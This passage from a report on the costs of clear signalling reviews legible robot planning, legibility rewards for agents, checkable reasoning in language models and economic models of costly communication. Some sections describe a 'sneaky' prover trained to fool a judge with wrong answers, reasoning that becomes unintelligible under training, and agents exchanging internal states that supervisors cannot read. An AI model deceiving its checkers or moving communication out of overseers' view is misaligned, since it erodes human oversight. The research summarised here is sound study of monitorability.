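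The experiment has two further limits. GPT-4 played the listener whenever a model was the speaker, so a human listener might have coped differently with the changing words. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The results are evidence that skill with language doesn't automatically bring this kind of economy, but they don't show that language models can't learn it. Hua and Artzi describe two earlier ways of training artificial speakers to adapt. Hawkins and colleagues (2020) kept updating a smaller model while it played, and Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained models to adapt to whoever they were playing with.

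### When the leader has to pay again

In the many-round example, the follower's understanding lapses every five rounds on average. A leader who noticed each lapse immediately could renew the signal in the next round. The follower would then always understand, which is worth 1 point a round, and the signals would cost an average of 0.4 points a round. Leaders who can't tell when the understanding has lapsed do much worse:

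| When the leader signals | Average gain per round, compared with never signalling |
|---|---|
| Every round | -1 |
| In the first round and after every failure | 0.20 |
| Every six rounds, the best fixed interval | 0.28 |
| In the first round and as soon as the understanding lapses | 0.60 |

Waiting for a failure works poorly here because a follower who doesn't understand still guesses right 90% of the time. A lapse takes ten rounds on average to cause a failure, which loses 10 points. A leader does better with an earlier warning, such as a follower who hesitates or whose timing gets worse. The leaders in the bottle experiment had this kind of information, because the gap between the two grasps could reveal a follower's doubt even when both people had grasped the right part.

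A lapse can happen because the follower forgets the goal or because the goal changes. A change can leave the follower worse off than at the start. A follower who is confident in the old goal may go the wrong way every time, so a signal that corrects the mistake is worth the full 10 points in a single round. But that follower may also give the signal less weight. In the maze model, a follower who is 70% sure of the old colour gives the leader's position only 80% as much weight as an undecided follower does.

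Maisto and colleagues tested changes of goal in their leaderless simulation by occasionally reversing one agent's belief, so that an agent which had favoured red now gave "both blue" a probability of 0.7. The pair usually needed one or a few trials to agree again. In the first trials, both agents had weak beliefs, so one could follow the other. After a reversal, both had strong beliefs and each went to the button it expected. If a similar reversal happened with a leader and a follower, the leader's uncertainty about the joint goal should rise again as the follower kept going to the wrong button, and the edge route would become attractive again.

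A new partner can also make earlier signals useless. A replacement nurse who has never heard of the "back meds" needs the patient to describe the small blue bottle. The patient can still save some effort by reusing the description that worked last time.

Frequent changes of partner make it harder to recover the cost of a signal. If the leader in the example has a 50% chance of getting a new partner after each round, the understanding survives each round with a probability of only 0.4. Signalling to a follower who already guesses right nine times out of ten then returns 1.7 points, which is less than the signal costs. But a new partner will often know less than this follower. If the newcomer has only an even chance of guessing right, the signal gains 5 points in the first round alone, so the leader should signal even if the two will never meet again.

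## Clear behaviour in teams of artificial agents

The robot hand reaching for a cup could plan its whole path in advance and score it for legibility. Many artificial agents can't, because they choose one action at a time and don't know exactly where each will lead. Such a leader needs a way to judge, at every step, how much an action will reveal about its goal. It also needs a partner that uses that information, which may be another program, a person or, for a language model, a team that has to read what the leader writes.

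### A reward for clear decisions

Researchers usually describe such choices as a *Markov decision problem*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and a reward for each step. The value of an action, written $Q^*$, is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. An action has a different value for each goal the agent might have.

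*Guess what I'm doing* (2022) uses these values to define a policy-legible Markov decision problem, or PoLMDP. If all $N$ possible objectives are equally likely beforehand, a leader whose true objective is number $n$ gets this reward for taking action $a$ in state $x$:

$$r_{\text{leg}}(x,a) = P(r_n \mid x,a) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_n^*(x,a)\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp\left(\beta\, Q_m^*(x,a)\right)}$$

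Here $r_n$ is the reward function for the true objective, and $\beta$ sets how strongly an observer expects efficient behaviour. The reward is the probability the observer would assign to the true objective after seeing that action in that state.

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time towards one of two shelves. Shelf A is five squares ahead and three to the left, and shelf B is five ahead and three to the right. Each move subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, and arriving adds 10. A step ahead is worth 2 whichever shelf the robot is going to, so the observer learns nothing from it. A step to the left is worth 2 if the robot is going to A but 0 if it is going to B, because the robot would then have to step back. With $\beta$ at 1, an observer who sees a step to the left gives shelf A a probability of 0.88.

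The robot reaches A in eight moves whether it goes left first or ahead first, so it can make its goal clear without extra moves. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) describes a related method that adds a legibility term to an agent's existing way of choosing actions. The term mainly changes decisions in states where the agent's preferred action would also be likely under another goal.

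Distance affects a PoLMDP leader's reward only through the $Q$-values, so the leader doesn't weigh clarity directly against the ordinary task reward and may take a long detour. In an example from *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025), an agent collecting a golden apple keeps as far as it can from the other apples instead of taking the direct path past them.

### Keeping track of what the follower believes

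The PoLMDP reward scores each action as if the observer had just started watching. Suppose a leader makes three moves in a row, each twice as likely if it is going to shelf A as if it is not. A follower who remembers the moves becomes 67%, then 80%, then 89% sure of A, while one who judges each move separately stays at 67%. The leader's position preserves some of this history, since a robot that has been going left will be on the left.

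Planning for a follower with a memory takes much more computation. On a board of 100 squares, a PoLMDP leader has to work out what to do in 100 places. If there are four possible goals and the leader also tracks the follower's belief in steps of ten percentage points, each square has 286 possible beliefs, which makes 28,600 situations. The follower may also miss some of the moves. In a maze studied in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the leader's best policy depended on how reliably the observer could see the leader.

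Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid much of this planning by letting agents learn from experience. Where TeamReg penalised agents that were hard to predict, this method rewards an agent for moving its partners' beliefs towards its true goal. At each step the leader receives

$$\tilde r_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \beta\left(D_{t-1} - D_t\right)$$

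where $r_{t-1}$ is the task reward, $D_t$ is the divergence between the follower's estimated belief and the truth, and $\beta$ is now the weight on legibility. If $D$ is minus the natural logarithm of the follower's belief in the true goal, a move that raises this belief from 25% to 50% earns 0.69 times $\beta$. (Liu and colleagues write the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the opposite order, which would make it infinite as long as the follower had any doubt, so their program presumably computed something slightly different.)

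With the belief-based bonus, the leader earns nothing for further clarity once the follower is certain of the goal, so it has a reason to stop making its actions clearer. A PoLMDP leader, by contrast, gets the same reward for a clear action whether or not the follower already knows the goal. The belief-based bonus also limits how much the leader can earn by wandering about, because the leader loses any bonus for informing the follower if the follower later becomes confused. Liu and colleagues object that it is hard to guarantee that a PoLMDP agent will reach its goal at all.

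In one example of how clear behaviour helps, two agents have to meet at an exit only the leader knows. If the leader takes its shortest route, two exits look equally likely for the first five steps, so the follower has to trail behind it and the pair needs 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut, and the total falls to 16.

In a larger maze with four exits, agents trained with a legibility weight of 0.01 scored an average of 0.89, excluding the legibility bonus, compared with 0.54 for the best of the standard learning methods. That comparison overstates the bonus's effect, because the agents trained with it also inferred each other's goals and the standard ones didn't. Comparing the same agents at different weights is more informative. With no weight on legibility, the follower guessed the exit correctly less than 70% of the time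 and needed nearly half the journey to make its guess. As the weight increased, its accuracy rose to nearly 100% and it needed only about a quarter of the journey.

But when Liu and colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the team's score fell considerably, even though the follower understood the leader better. They think the leader focused too much on showing its intention and too little on reaching the exit. The same happened with two other learning algorithms. One of these succeeded in 15% of episodes without the bonus and 20% with a small one, so clearer behaviour didn't make up for being bad at the task.

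### Foraging with a legible leader

Faria and colleagues tested whether one legible agent helps a team. They used PoLMDP partly because Liu and colleagues' method assumes that every agent is trying to be legible. In each team, a leader knew the order in which the team had to complete its objectives, and a follower had to infer the next objective from the leader's actions. The leader was either efficient or legible, while the follower was always efficient. The researchers first trained an efficient pair, then kept the follower fixed while the legible leader learned to work with it.

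In the foraging task, two agents had to collect six food items from a square grid and could pick up each item only when they were together. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations for each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes, from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20, with the same starting positions and order of items for both kinds of leader.

A legible leader helped little on two of the small grids. On the 5 by 5 grid, teams took an average of 38 steps with a legible leader and 39 with an efficient one, and on the 8 by 8 grid they took 54 and 55. On the other five sizes, teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner. With a legible leader, followers identified each item half a step to a full step earlier on grids up to 8 by 8, and about 8 to 17 steps earlier on the three largest.

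On the 8 by 8 grid, the follower understood the leader sooner by a statistically clear margin, but the team saved only about one step in 55. A confused follower is never far from the right item on a small grid, whereas on a large one it can walk a long way in the wrong direction and the leader has more routes to choose from.

Faria and colleagues removed one starting position from the results for each of the two smallest grids and five from the 7 by 7 grid, because the simulator failed to register an attempt to pick up food. They dropped the matching runs for both leaders, so the removals probably made little difference.

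They also call the follower's faster inference on the 5 by 5 grid significant but give a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This looks like a misprint, because the test statistic they report (26,755.5 for two groups of 249 runs) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008. Their p-value for finishing times on the 6 by 6 grid seems to have lost a zero in the same way (0.03 instead of 0.003), but the one for the 20 by 20 grid is correct. The 5 by 5 result is therefore probably significant, although the gain was at most one step per item.

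The roles never changed, which is a more important limitation. The leader knew the full order of the items and the follower knew none of it, so signalling should have helped most in this setup. If each agent knew part of the plan, both might have to take clearer routes, and each would have less time to watch the other. Faria and colleagues suggest testing teams without a single leader.

### When clarity helps a rival

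In Faria and colleagues' other task, two hunters had to surround and catch seven prey, one after another. The prey moved as far from the hunters as they could. Each kind of leader had 200 runs on each grid.

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, efficient leader | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Did the follower identify the next prey sooner with a legible leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | about 113 | about 90 | Yes |
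| 15 by 15 | about 135 | about 135 | Yes |
| 20 by 20 | about 315 | about 315 | No, about 41 steps with either |

When a legible leader helped the follower, the follower identified each prey about 1 to 2.5 steps sooner, but on the 15 by 15 grid this didn't make the team faster. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that goes straight for its target gives the prey less chance to cluster, while a legible leader loses some of its advantage by moving less efficiently. They propose that a leader should move legibly while the prey are spread out and switch to the fastest approach when the prey start to cluster.

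These prey didn't try to work out which of them the hunters were after, so they benefited only from the extra time. A rival that could read the signal might do more harm, as when the other team learns where to stand from the volleyball player's exaggerated pass. The experiment therefore probably understates the disadvantage of clarity against an intelligent opponent.

The route example, in which success is worth 10 and the clear route costs 2, can include this cost. Suppose that without a signal a rival is as likely as the follower to guess the destination, with probability $p$, and that the team loses $L$ if the rival gets it right. If the rival understands the signal as well as the follower does, it is worth sending when

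$$(1-p)(10-L) > 2$$

With two equally likely rooms, the signal is worth sending only if $L$ is below 6. If $L$ is 10, meaning that the rival's knowledge does as much harm as the follower's does good, the signal is never worth sending, however little the follower knows. But if the rival notices the signal only half the time, the expected harm is halved, and in the two-room case the signal is worth sending for any $L$ below 12. The leader can therefore gain a lot by finding a signal that only the follower notices.

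*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a planner for this purpose. Each observer can see part of a room and has a weight from -1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The planner starts with a straight path, tries random variations and keeps those that score better. The scoring adapts Dragan and colleagues' legibility score, but counts only the part of the path that each observer can see. The robot can deal with a hostile observer by heading for a decoy goal and turning away late, or by keeping out of sight.

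| What the observers could see | Legibility to the friendly observer, straight path → planned path | Legibility to the hostile observer, straight path → planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Partly different areas, robot uses a decoy | 0.438 → 0.539 | 0.438 → 0.294 |
| Partly different areas, robot avoids the hostile observer | 0.438 → 0.540 | 0.438 → 0 |
| Friendly observer's area (weight 1) inside the hostile one's (weight -0.25), decoy | 0.431 → 0.390 | 0.442 → 0.400 |
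| Hostile observer's area (weight -1) inside the friendly one's (weight 0.25), decoy | 0.442 → 0.369 | 0.431 → 0.368 |

When the robot could pass through an area that only the friendly observer could see, its movement became more legible to the friendly observer and less legible to the hostile one. When one observer's area lay completely inside the other's, legibility fell by about the same amount for both. In the third row, the friendly observer was given four times the weight of the hostile one, but the planned path was still less legible to the friendly observer than a straight line.

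Avoiding the rival looks slightly better in the table than it would be in practice, because Yammanuru and colleagues score an observer who never sees the robot as zero. A rival who knows there are three possible goals can still guess right one time in three. A rival who has been misled by the same decoy several times may also learn to expect it.

Even without a rival, how clear a path is depends on what the observer can see. When a single friendly observer could see only part of the room, the path that would have been clearest to someone who saw everything scored 0.333, because it left the observer's view. A straight line scored 0.440 and the planner's path 0.452. A leader that takes a long detour to be clear can therefore tell its partner less than if it had gone straight.

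Yammanuru and colleagues don't report how much longer the planned paths were, but they show that the paths became more extreme the longer the planner ran. Paths with higher scores could therefore be considerably longer. They also assumed that the observers stayed still and that the robot knew exactly what each could see and which side each was on.

### What legible plans cost

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, directly measure the extra length of legible plans. The newest research they cite is from 2020, so much of the work may be several years old. To produce legible plans, they use ordinary planning software, which takes a list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. They use the software to generate up to 200 different plans for the same goal, then score how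 well each plan reveals that goal from start to finish. They subtract a penalty for every action and pick the plan with the best total.

They tried this on nine standard planning problems, with ten versions of each and four candidate goals. Here are some of the results for an observer who sees every action, relative to the shortest plan:

| Problem | Legibility, no length penalty | Length, no length penalty | Legibility, penalty of 0.01 per action | Length, penalty of 0.01 per action |
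|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

How much longer a plan must be to become clearer depends heavily on the task. In the campus problem, a plan 10% longer was 32% more legible, while in the grid problem a plan 35% longer was barely clearer. In blocks-world, where the agent rearranges stacks of blocks, and in logistics, the agent could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions. The resulting plans were several times longer than necessary, and a person watching would probably not have found them clear.

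Considering more plans led to the same problem. Without a length penalty, going from 50 candidate plans to 200 raised average legibility from 1.31 to 1.54 times that of the shortest plan, but length rose from 1.36 to 2.09 times. With a penalty of 0.1 per action, the plans were almost as short as possible but only about 1% more legible than the shortest plan. Designers therefore have to choose how much extra length to accept for clarity in each task, since a penalty that works for one task may leave plans for another barely clearer or needlessly long.

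The leader also has to plan for the world as the follower sees it. Persiani and Hellström give the example of a robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that aren't on the map. To show which room it is going to, it chooses a route that would look distinctive on an empty map, even though this takes it over some of the obstacles.

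None of these experiments with Markov decision problems or planners had a human partner. The simulated followers usually infer goals using the kind of rule the leader's designers assumed, so they misunderstand the leader less often than people would. There is less evidence from people, but it is encouraging. Persiani and Hellström describe a 2015 experiment by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to act on their prediction of a robot's goal. Legible movements made the robot seem easier to interpret, made the interaction more fluent and gave people a stronger sense of collaborating. In *Guess what I'm doing*, people tried to infer a mobile robot's goal from its actions, but the experiment didn't test whether understanding the robot made them better teammates.

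### Answers that a partner can check

A language model's actions are mostly text, so its partner needs to follow an argument rather than a physical movement. Developers often train models to reason in writing before they answer and reward them only for correct answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this training can make the reasoning harder to follow. As a model from the GPT-4 family got better at school mathematics, it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible while the answers stayed correct. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

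To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller model that judges its solutions. Sometimes they told the prover to be helpful and rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the judge. At other times they told it to be sneaky and rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced the judge. The judge learned from both kinds of solution, so it became harder to fool.

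As this training went on, people checked the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before this training, and more of them were correct. But the model was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% for the first model and 80% for the second.

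The training also worked only when the judge was neither too weak nor too strong. It became unstable when the judge was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, measured in training compute. When the judge was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, perhaps because a judge that can understand any solution gives the prover little incentive to be clear.

Kim and Lee think the tax arises largely because one model has to find the answer and make it easy to check at the same time. They divided the work between a solver, trained only to be correct, and a translator that rewrites its solutions for a smaller judge. When the solver was wrong, the translator lost reward for being convincing. On a set of school mathematics problems, the results were:

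| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Single model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |

The translator almost eliminates the loss of accuracy, but it requires extra computation because a second model has to rewrite the solution. This resembles a leader who takes the direct route and then sends a note. Kim and Lee also suggest that the single model may have done poorly because it had no room to reason privately before writing its proof. If so, much of the loss might disappear once a model can work through a problem privately before presenting its solution.

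They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they used small models from 2023 and 2024. Their translator counts as faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, so it can give the partner a good argument for that answer without showing how the solver reached it.

More recent models seem to show a similar trade-off. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected more than 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long opening portions of each and measured how often the weaker models could then finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, answered 81% of the problems correctly but ranked second to last in how much its reasoning helped the weaker models. Across all 12, accuracy was mildly negatively correlated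 with this help (-0.39).

Being clear partly meant writing more. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem and ranked seventh at helping weaker models, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. But a model can be accurate or brief and still be clear. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and ranked first at helping weaker ones, and the ranking stayed broadly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length.

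Missing steps may help a weaker reader more than simpler sentences would. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a language the reader doesn't know can have perfect coverage and no legibility. A terse proof can be legible but leave out steps, and a strong model may omit a step because it can reach the answer without writing the step out. Roytburg and colleagues tested only models as readers, so their results don't show how much the extra text would help a person.

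### The price of a message

When several language models work as a team, reading a message often takes more computation in total than writing it. *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that communicating in ordinary language takes about twice the computation of writing the message alone, because the recipient has to process it too. The total grows with each additional reader. If four agents work in sequence and each reads everything before it, the first agent writes a 1,000-token message and the other three together read 3,000 tokens. An agent that makes itself clear through long explanations could therefore leave most of the resulting computation to its partners.

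*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared five ways for an agent to pass on its work, from the full text of its reasoning to the bare result. The agents were Qwen3 models in teams that either exchanged separate pieces of evidence or took turns planning, criticising, revising and solving. Passing on the full reasoning used many tokens and rarely gave the best results. No short format worked best in both kinds of team, since a bare conclusion could be enough when agents worked in a fixed sequence but not for a partner that had seen different evidence.

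They then designed a message with three parts: what the sender has done or wants done next, the evidence for it, and the result. Removing parts shows what each contributes. On questions that required two agents to combine evidence, they scored the answers by their overlap with the correct wording, out of 100:

| Contents of the message | Score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Action, evidence and result | 69.9 | 6,704 |
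| Evidence and result | 64.9 | 6,826 |
| Action and result | 65.2 | 6,741 |
| Result only | 64.3 | 7,571 |

Agents used the most tokens when their messages were the barest. Huang and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since a recipient can do less with a result without the evidence for it. In an earlier comparison, agents that passed on only their finished work also took more turns, apparently because they lacked cues about when to stop. A few more words from the sender can therefore save both agents several rounds of conversation. The language models in the reference games, by contrast, wasted words by repeating what their partners already knew.

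Huang and colleagues report that their format used 38.7% fewer tokens on average than three other methods. Much of this saving comes from the comparison with debates among four agents, which use a great many tokens. The saving was about 8% against the alternative that used the fewest tokens on the questions in the table. Debate was sometimes more accurate. On one mathematics competition, the smallest model answered 70.8% of problems correctly with debate and 67.5% with the short messages, but debate took about four times as many tokens.

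They also tried the format in two systems that repair software. In one, the number of problems solved rose from 97 to 115 out of 500, and the tokens used per solved problem fell by 10%. In the other, a single agent that rereads its own notes, the number solved fell from 128 to 121, but the tokens used per solved problem fell by 47%. This suggests that clear writing can also save tokens when the reader is the same agent a few steps later.

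Like the leader who might do better to signal to everyone, an agent can use more effort working out who needs a message than it saves by not sending it. *MASBench* (2026) compared agents that chose when and to whom to write with agents that sent messages at random. The selective agents always sent fewer tokens, but with two of the underlying models they used more tokens overall, because they had to generate text to make each decision. Training can do some of this work in advance. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Optima, a method that trains agents to write short, readable messages that help with the task.

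Agents can communicate without words by passing on some of the numbers that represent a model's internal state. *Beyond tokens* points out that these numbers can carry information that a written message loses, such as the alternatives the sender considered and how uncertain it was. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) reports on agents that revised their answers to a set of medical questions after hearing from a partner. Each revision took an average of 23.2 seconds and 979 output tokens with full written messages, compared with 14.5 seconds and 583 tokens with one kind of internal message. These figures come from logs rather than a controlled comparison, and they leave out some of the computation needed to prepare the internal messages.

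The signals that take two programs the least effort to exchange may be useless to the people supervising them, who can't read them. Keeping communication in ordinary language takes extra effort, which the team makes partly for an outside observer. It is hard to say how well developers are keeping their models' reasoning readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence about this but define legibility differently.

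## When the benefit is shared but the sender pays

Understanding a signal also takes effort, which this report has mostly left out so far. A follower has to watch the leader's movements, and a supervisor has to read what a team of programs writes. A clear explanation doesn't help somebody who isn't listening. Since both partners have to make an effort, each may be tempted to leave it to the other.

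Suppose a speaker makes effort $x$ and a listener makes effort $y$, each between 0 and 1, and the chance that the listener understands is $x$ times $y$. Each of them gains 3 from understanding and pays 2 times the square of their own effort, so the speaker's payoff is

$$3xy - 2x^2$$

If both make full effort, the listener is certain to understand and each gets a payoff of 1. But the speaker can raise its own payoff to 1.125 by cutting its effort to 0.75, which lowers the listener's payoff to 0.25. Each one's best reply is three-quarters of the other's effort, so the listener then cuts to 0.56 and the speaker to 0.42. After ten cuts the latest effort is about 6% of the maximum, and it keeps falling towards zero even though both want the same outcome.

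If each person counts the pair's gain of 6 instead of only their own 3, each one's best effort is 1.5 times the other's, up to the maximum of 1. When both make full effort, neither gains by cutting back. Zero effort is still an equilibrium, because neither gains by trying alone, but it is unstable. If one person makes an effort of 0.1, the other's best reply is 0.15, and they can keep increasing their efforts from there. A fixed cost can prevent this. If making any effort costs an extra 0.2, it's worth starting only when the partner's effort is at least 0.21.

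Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, analyse a more general version of this problem. They also multiply the two efforts to get the chance of understanding, but they let the cost of effort rise much more steeply near the maximum, so sender and receiver can settle on partial effort instead of falling to zero. When either person's stake in the outcome falls, both try less. With start-up costs, a small fall in one person's stake can end communication.

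In their model, trust can also make a speaker less clear. Suppose an adviser always wants a manager to approve a proposal, but doesn't know whether it suits the firm. The manager gains 10 points by approving a proposal that suits the firm and loses 10 by approving one that doesn't. If the manager thinks there is a 49% chance that it suits, they will approve it only after an explanation shows that it does, so the adviser has a reason to explain. At 51%, the manager would approve it without an explanation, so the adviser has nothing to gain from giving one. The manager then makes 0.2 points on average. With a full explanation, the manager could have rejected the bad proposals and averaged 5.1 points, before subtracting the effort of listening.

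This happens only when the listener can act without understanding. A programmer who has to build something from a mentor's instructions can't simply approve them. When the listener must understand in order to act, Dewatripont and Tirole find that both people gain as their interests become more aligned.

*Communication and Influence* (Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat, 2011) extends the problem to any number of people. Each person wants to suit their actions to their own conditions and also to match what others do. They can put effort into talking, which makes the messages they send more accurate, and into listening, which makes the messages they receive more accurate. They generally put too little effort into both, because they ignore how much it would benefit everyone else.

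Talking falls further short of what is best for the group than listening does. When the two take equal effort, the group as a whole would do best with the same amount of each, but in groups of more than two, people put less effort into talking. This is because a listener can use the information directly, while a speaker benefits only if the listener acts on it. The model also predicts that when some members of an organisation become more dependent on one another, they talk less to everybody else, and the others try harder to follow what they are doing.

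### Waiting for the other person to write

Two people often need only one message to coordinate, and each would prefer the other to send it. Andersson and Holm (2013), in *Speech Is Silver, Silence Is Golden*, report an experiment in which pairs of players chose between two markets, X and Y. Each player earned 24 if they entered different markets and 8 if they entered the same one. A player could also stay out for a guaranteed 12, or try to enter both. The two markets were equally attractive, so players had no obvious way to divide them up without talking.

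Before choosing, the players had 90 seconds to chat. In some rounds chatting was free, and in others a player paid 3 or 5 points when they sent their first message. Reading was always free. The 62 players met a new partner in each round.

| Messages | Average wait for the first message | Neither wrote | Only one wrote | Both wrote | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | | | | | 11.4 to 13.2 |
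| Free | 2 to 7 seconds | 0% | 0 to 2% | 98 to 100% | 21.5 to 23.6 |
| 3 points | 34 to 37 seconds | 1 to 4% | 52 to 56% | 40 to 47% | 19.5 to 20.0 |
| 5 points | 42 seconds | 4% | 57% | 39% | 18.4 |

When messages were free, players started writing almost immediately and nearly always replied. When messages cost something, pairs took over half a minute on average to start, and in most games only one player wrote. Andersson and Holm interpret the delay as a sign of free-riding in *Free-riding on Communication* (2010), an earlier account of the experiment. They also quote a chat in which one player offered to take either market, so the partner had to pay for a message to settle the matter. The partner then congratulated the first player on getting them to write too.

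A single message can settle who goes where, so one-way communication isn't wasteful in itself. A reply gives the sender some reassurance but takes another 3 or 5 points from the pair. The danger is that each player waits for the other to write, and neither sends a message.

Pairs seldom ended up with no message. Suppose both players had to decide at the same moment whether to pay 3 points to write, and that a pair with no message could expect 12 points each. Each player would do equally well by writing or staying silent if the other wrote three-quarters of the time. If both wrote that often, neither would write in 6% of games. At a cost of 5 points, the figure would be 17%. The actual figures were 4% or lower. The players had 90 seconds, so those who were holding out could see that nobody had written and give in before time ran out.

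The 2010 account's claim that no message was sent in 27 to 33% of costly rounds doesn't fit the table, and would make free-riding look far more damaging. That range matches the share of individual players who didn't write. Players still did much better with costly messages than with none. If the reported profits are net of message costs, the group that paid 5 points earned 5 points less than with free messages, and about 3.4 of those points went on the messages. So free-riding caused long delays and some poor coordination, but it rarely stopped people from communicating.

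### What a partner can infer from silence

*Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) uses a version of the stag hunt, a game in which partners already know what they would both like to do. A player who takes the safe action gets 800 whatever the partner does. A player who takes the efficient action gets 1,000 if the partner does the same and nothing otherwise. The efficient action is therefore worth the risk only if the partner is at least 80% likely to take it too.

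Blume and colleagues had 250 people play 40 rounds each, with a randomly chosen partner each time. In most versions, both players could first send a message naming one of the two actions. They decided at the same time whether to send one, so neither could wait to see whether the other did.

| Cost of a message | Players who sent the efficient message | Players who took the efficient action |
|---|---|---|
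| No messages available | | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

A cost of 10 was less than half a US cent and a twentieth of what each player stood to gain by coordinating, but it cut the use of messages by almost three-quarters. People still coordinated nearly as well as when messages were free, and much better than when they couldn't send any.

Players may have been drawing conclusions from their partners' silence. Suppose a message costs 100, and Ann and Bob both expect to stay silent and play safe for 800 each. If Bob unexpectedly pays to send the efficient message, he can then get at most 700 by playing safe, which is less than he expected from staying silent. Paying makes sense only if he plans to take the efficient action and hopes for 900. Ann can work this out, so she should take the efficient action too. Bob can therefore do better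 than 800 by paying, which means that staying silent and playing safe isn't stable.

Now suppose they both expect to pay for messages and get 900 each. If Bob stays silent, playing safe will give him only 800. His silence makes sense only if he is going for 1,000, so Ann can again expect him to take the efficient action. Explaining a partner's earlier choice by what the partner must be planning is called *forward induction*. Of the outcomes in which players don't randomise, it rules out all but the one where both stay silent and take the efficient action.

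The argument works only if a message costs something but is still worth paying for. If it costs 300, a sender could end up with at most 700, less than the safe 800, so nobody has a good reason to pay and Ann learns nothing when Bob doesn't. If messages are free, Bob loses nothing by sending one, so Ann may get nervous when he doesn't. The follower in the route example made a similar inference when the leader didn't take the clear route.

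Players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When neither sent a message, they took the efficient action 76% of the time if a message cost 10 and 72% if it cost 100, but only 23% if it cost 300. They didn't seem to need practice, since in the first round about 80% took the efficient action when messages cost 10 or 100, compared with 53% when messages were unavailable. The most common pattern at both of those costs was never to send a message, so most players hadn't first established trust by paying and then stopped.

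These results call for some caution because only three groups, each of ten people, had no messages available. Two of these drifted towards playing safe, while the third took the efficient action 85% of the time, so the average of 42% doesn't describe any of them well. The comparison with the five groups who faced a cost of 300 is stronger, because none of those took the efficient action more than 30% of the time. But in the first round, they took it about as often as people with no messages available, so their low figure came largely from later rounds.

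Trusting a silent partner also wasn't always profitable. When neither player sent a message, those who took the efficient action earned 891 on average if messages cost 100, clearly more than the safe 800. If messages cost 10, they earned 809, which is not clearly different from 800. I think the experiment shows that people can coordinate well without using an affordable message, but it's less clear that they do so by reasoning like Ann.

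Silence can reassure a partner only if both already know which action they want to take. In the market game, a silent player might be equally happy with X or Y, so the partner can't tell which one to avoid. People carrying a table to one of two rooms have the same problem if only the leader knows which room. They could agree beforehand that silence means they are going to the study, but they would have to communicate to make that agreement.

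### Why larger groups find it harder

Blume and colleagues doubt that their result holds for groups of more than two. Their example is a meeting of 30 people that is useless unless everyone attends. Two people who meet every week can assume the meeting is on unless one says otherwise, but with 30 people, small doubts about each person add up.

Economists study such situations with the *weakest-link game*, in which each player receives a benefit set by the lowest effort in the group, minus a deduction that grows with their own effort. Everyone does best when all players make the highest effort, but anyone who exceeds the group's lowest effort wastes the difference.

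Kriss, Blume and Weber (2016), in *Coordination with decentralized costly communication*, found that even small costs sharply reduced the number of messages people sent in a game of this sort, which they presented as a problem for a firm and its employees. Dietrichson and Jochem (2014), in *Organizational coordination and costly communication with boundedly rational agents*, report figures from an earlier version of that study. Groups of nine played eight rounds. Of the 14 groups with costly, optional messages, only four finished above the lowest effort level, and only one reached the highest. Players sent fewer messages as the rounds went on.

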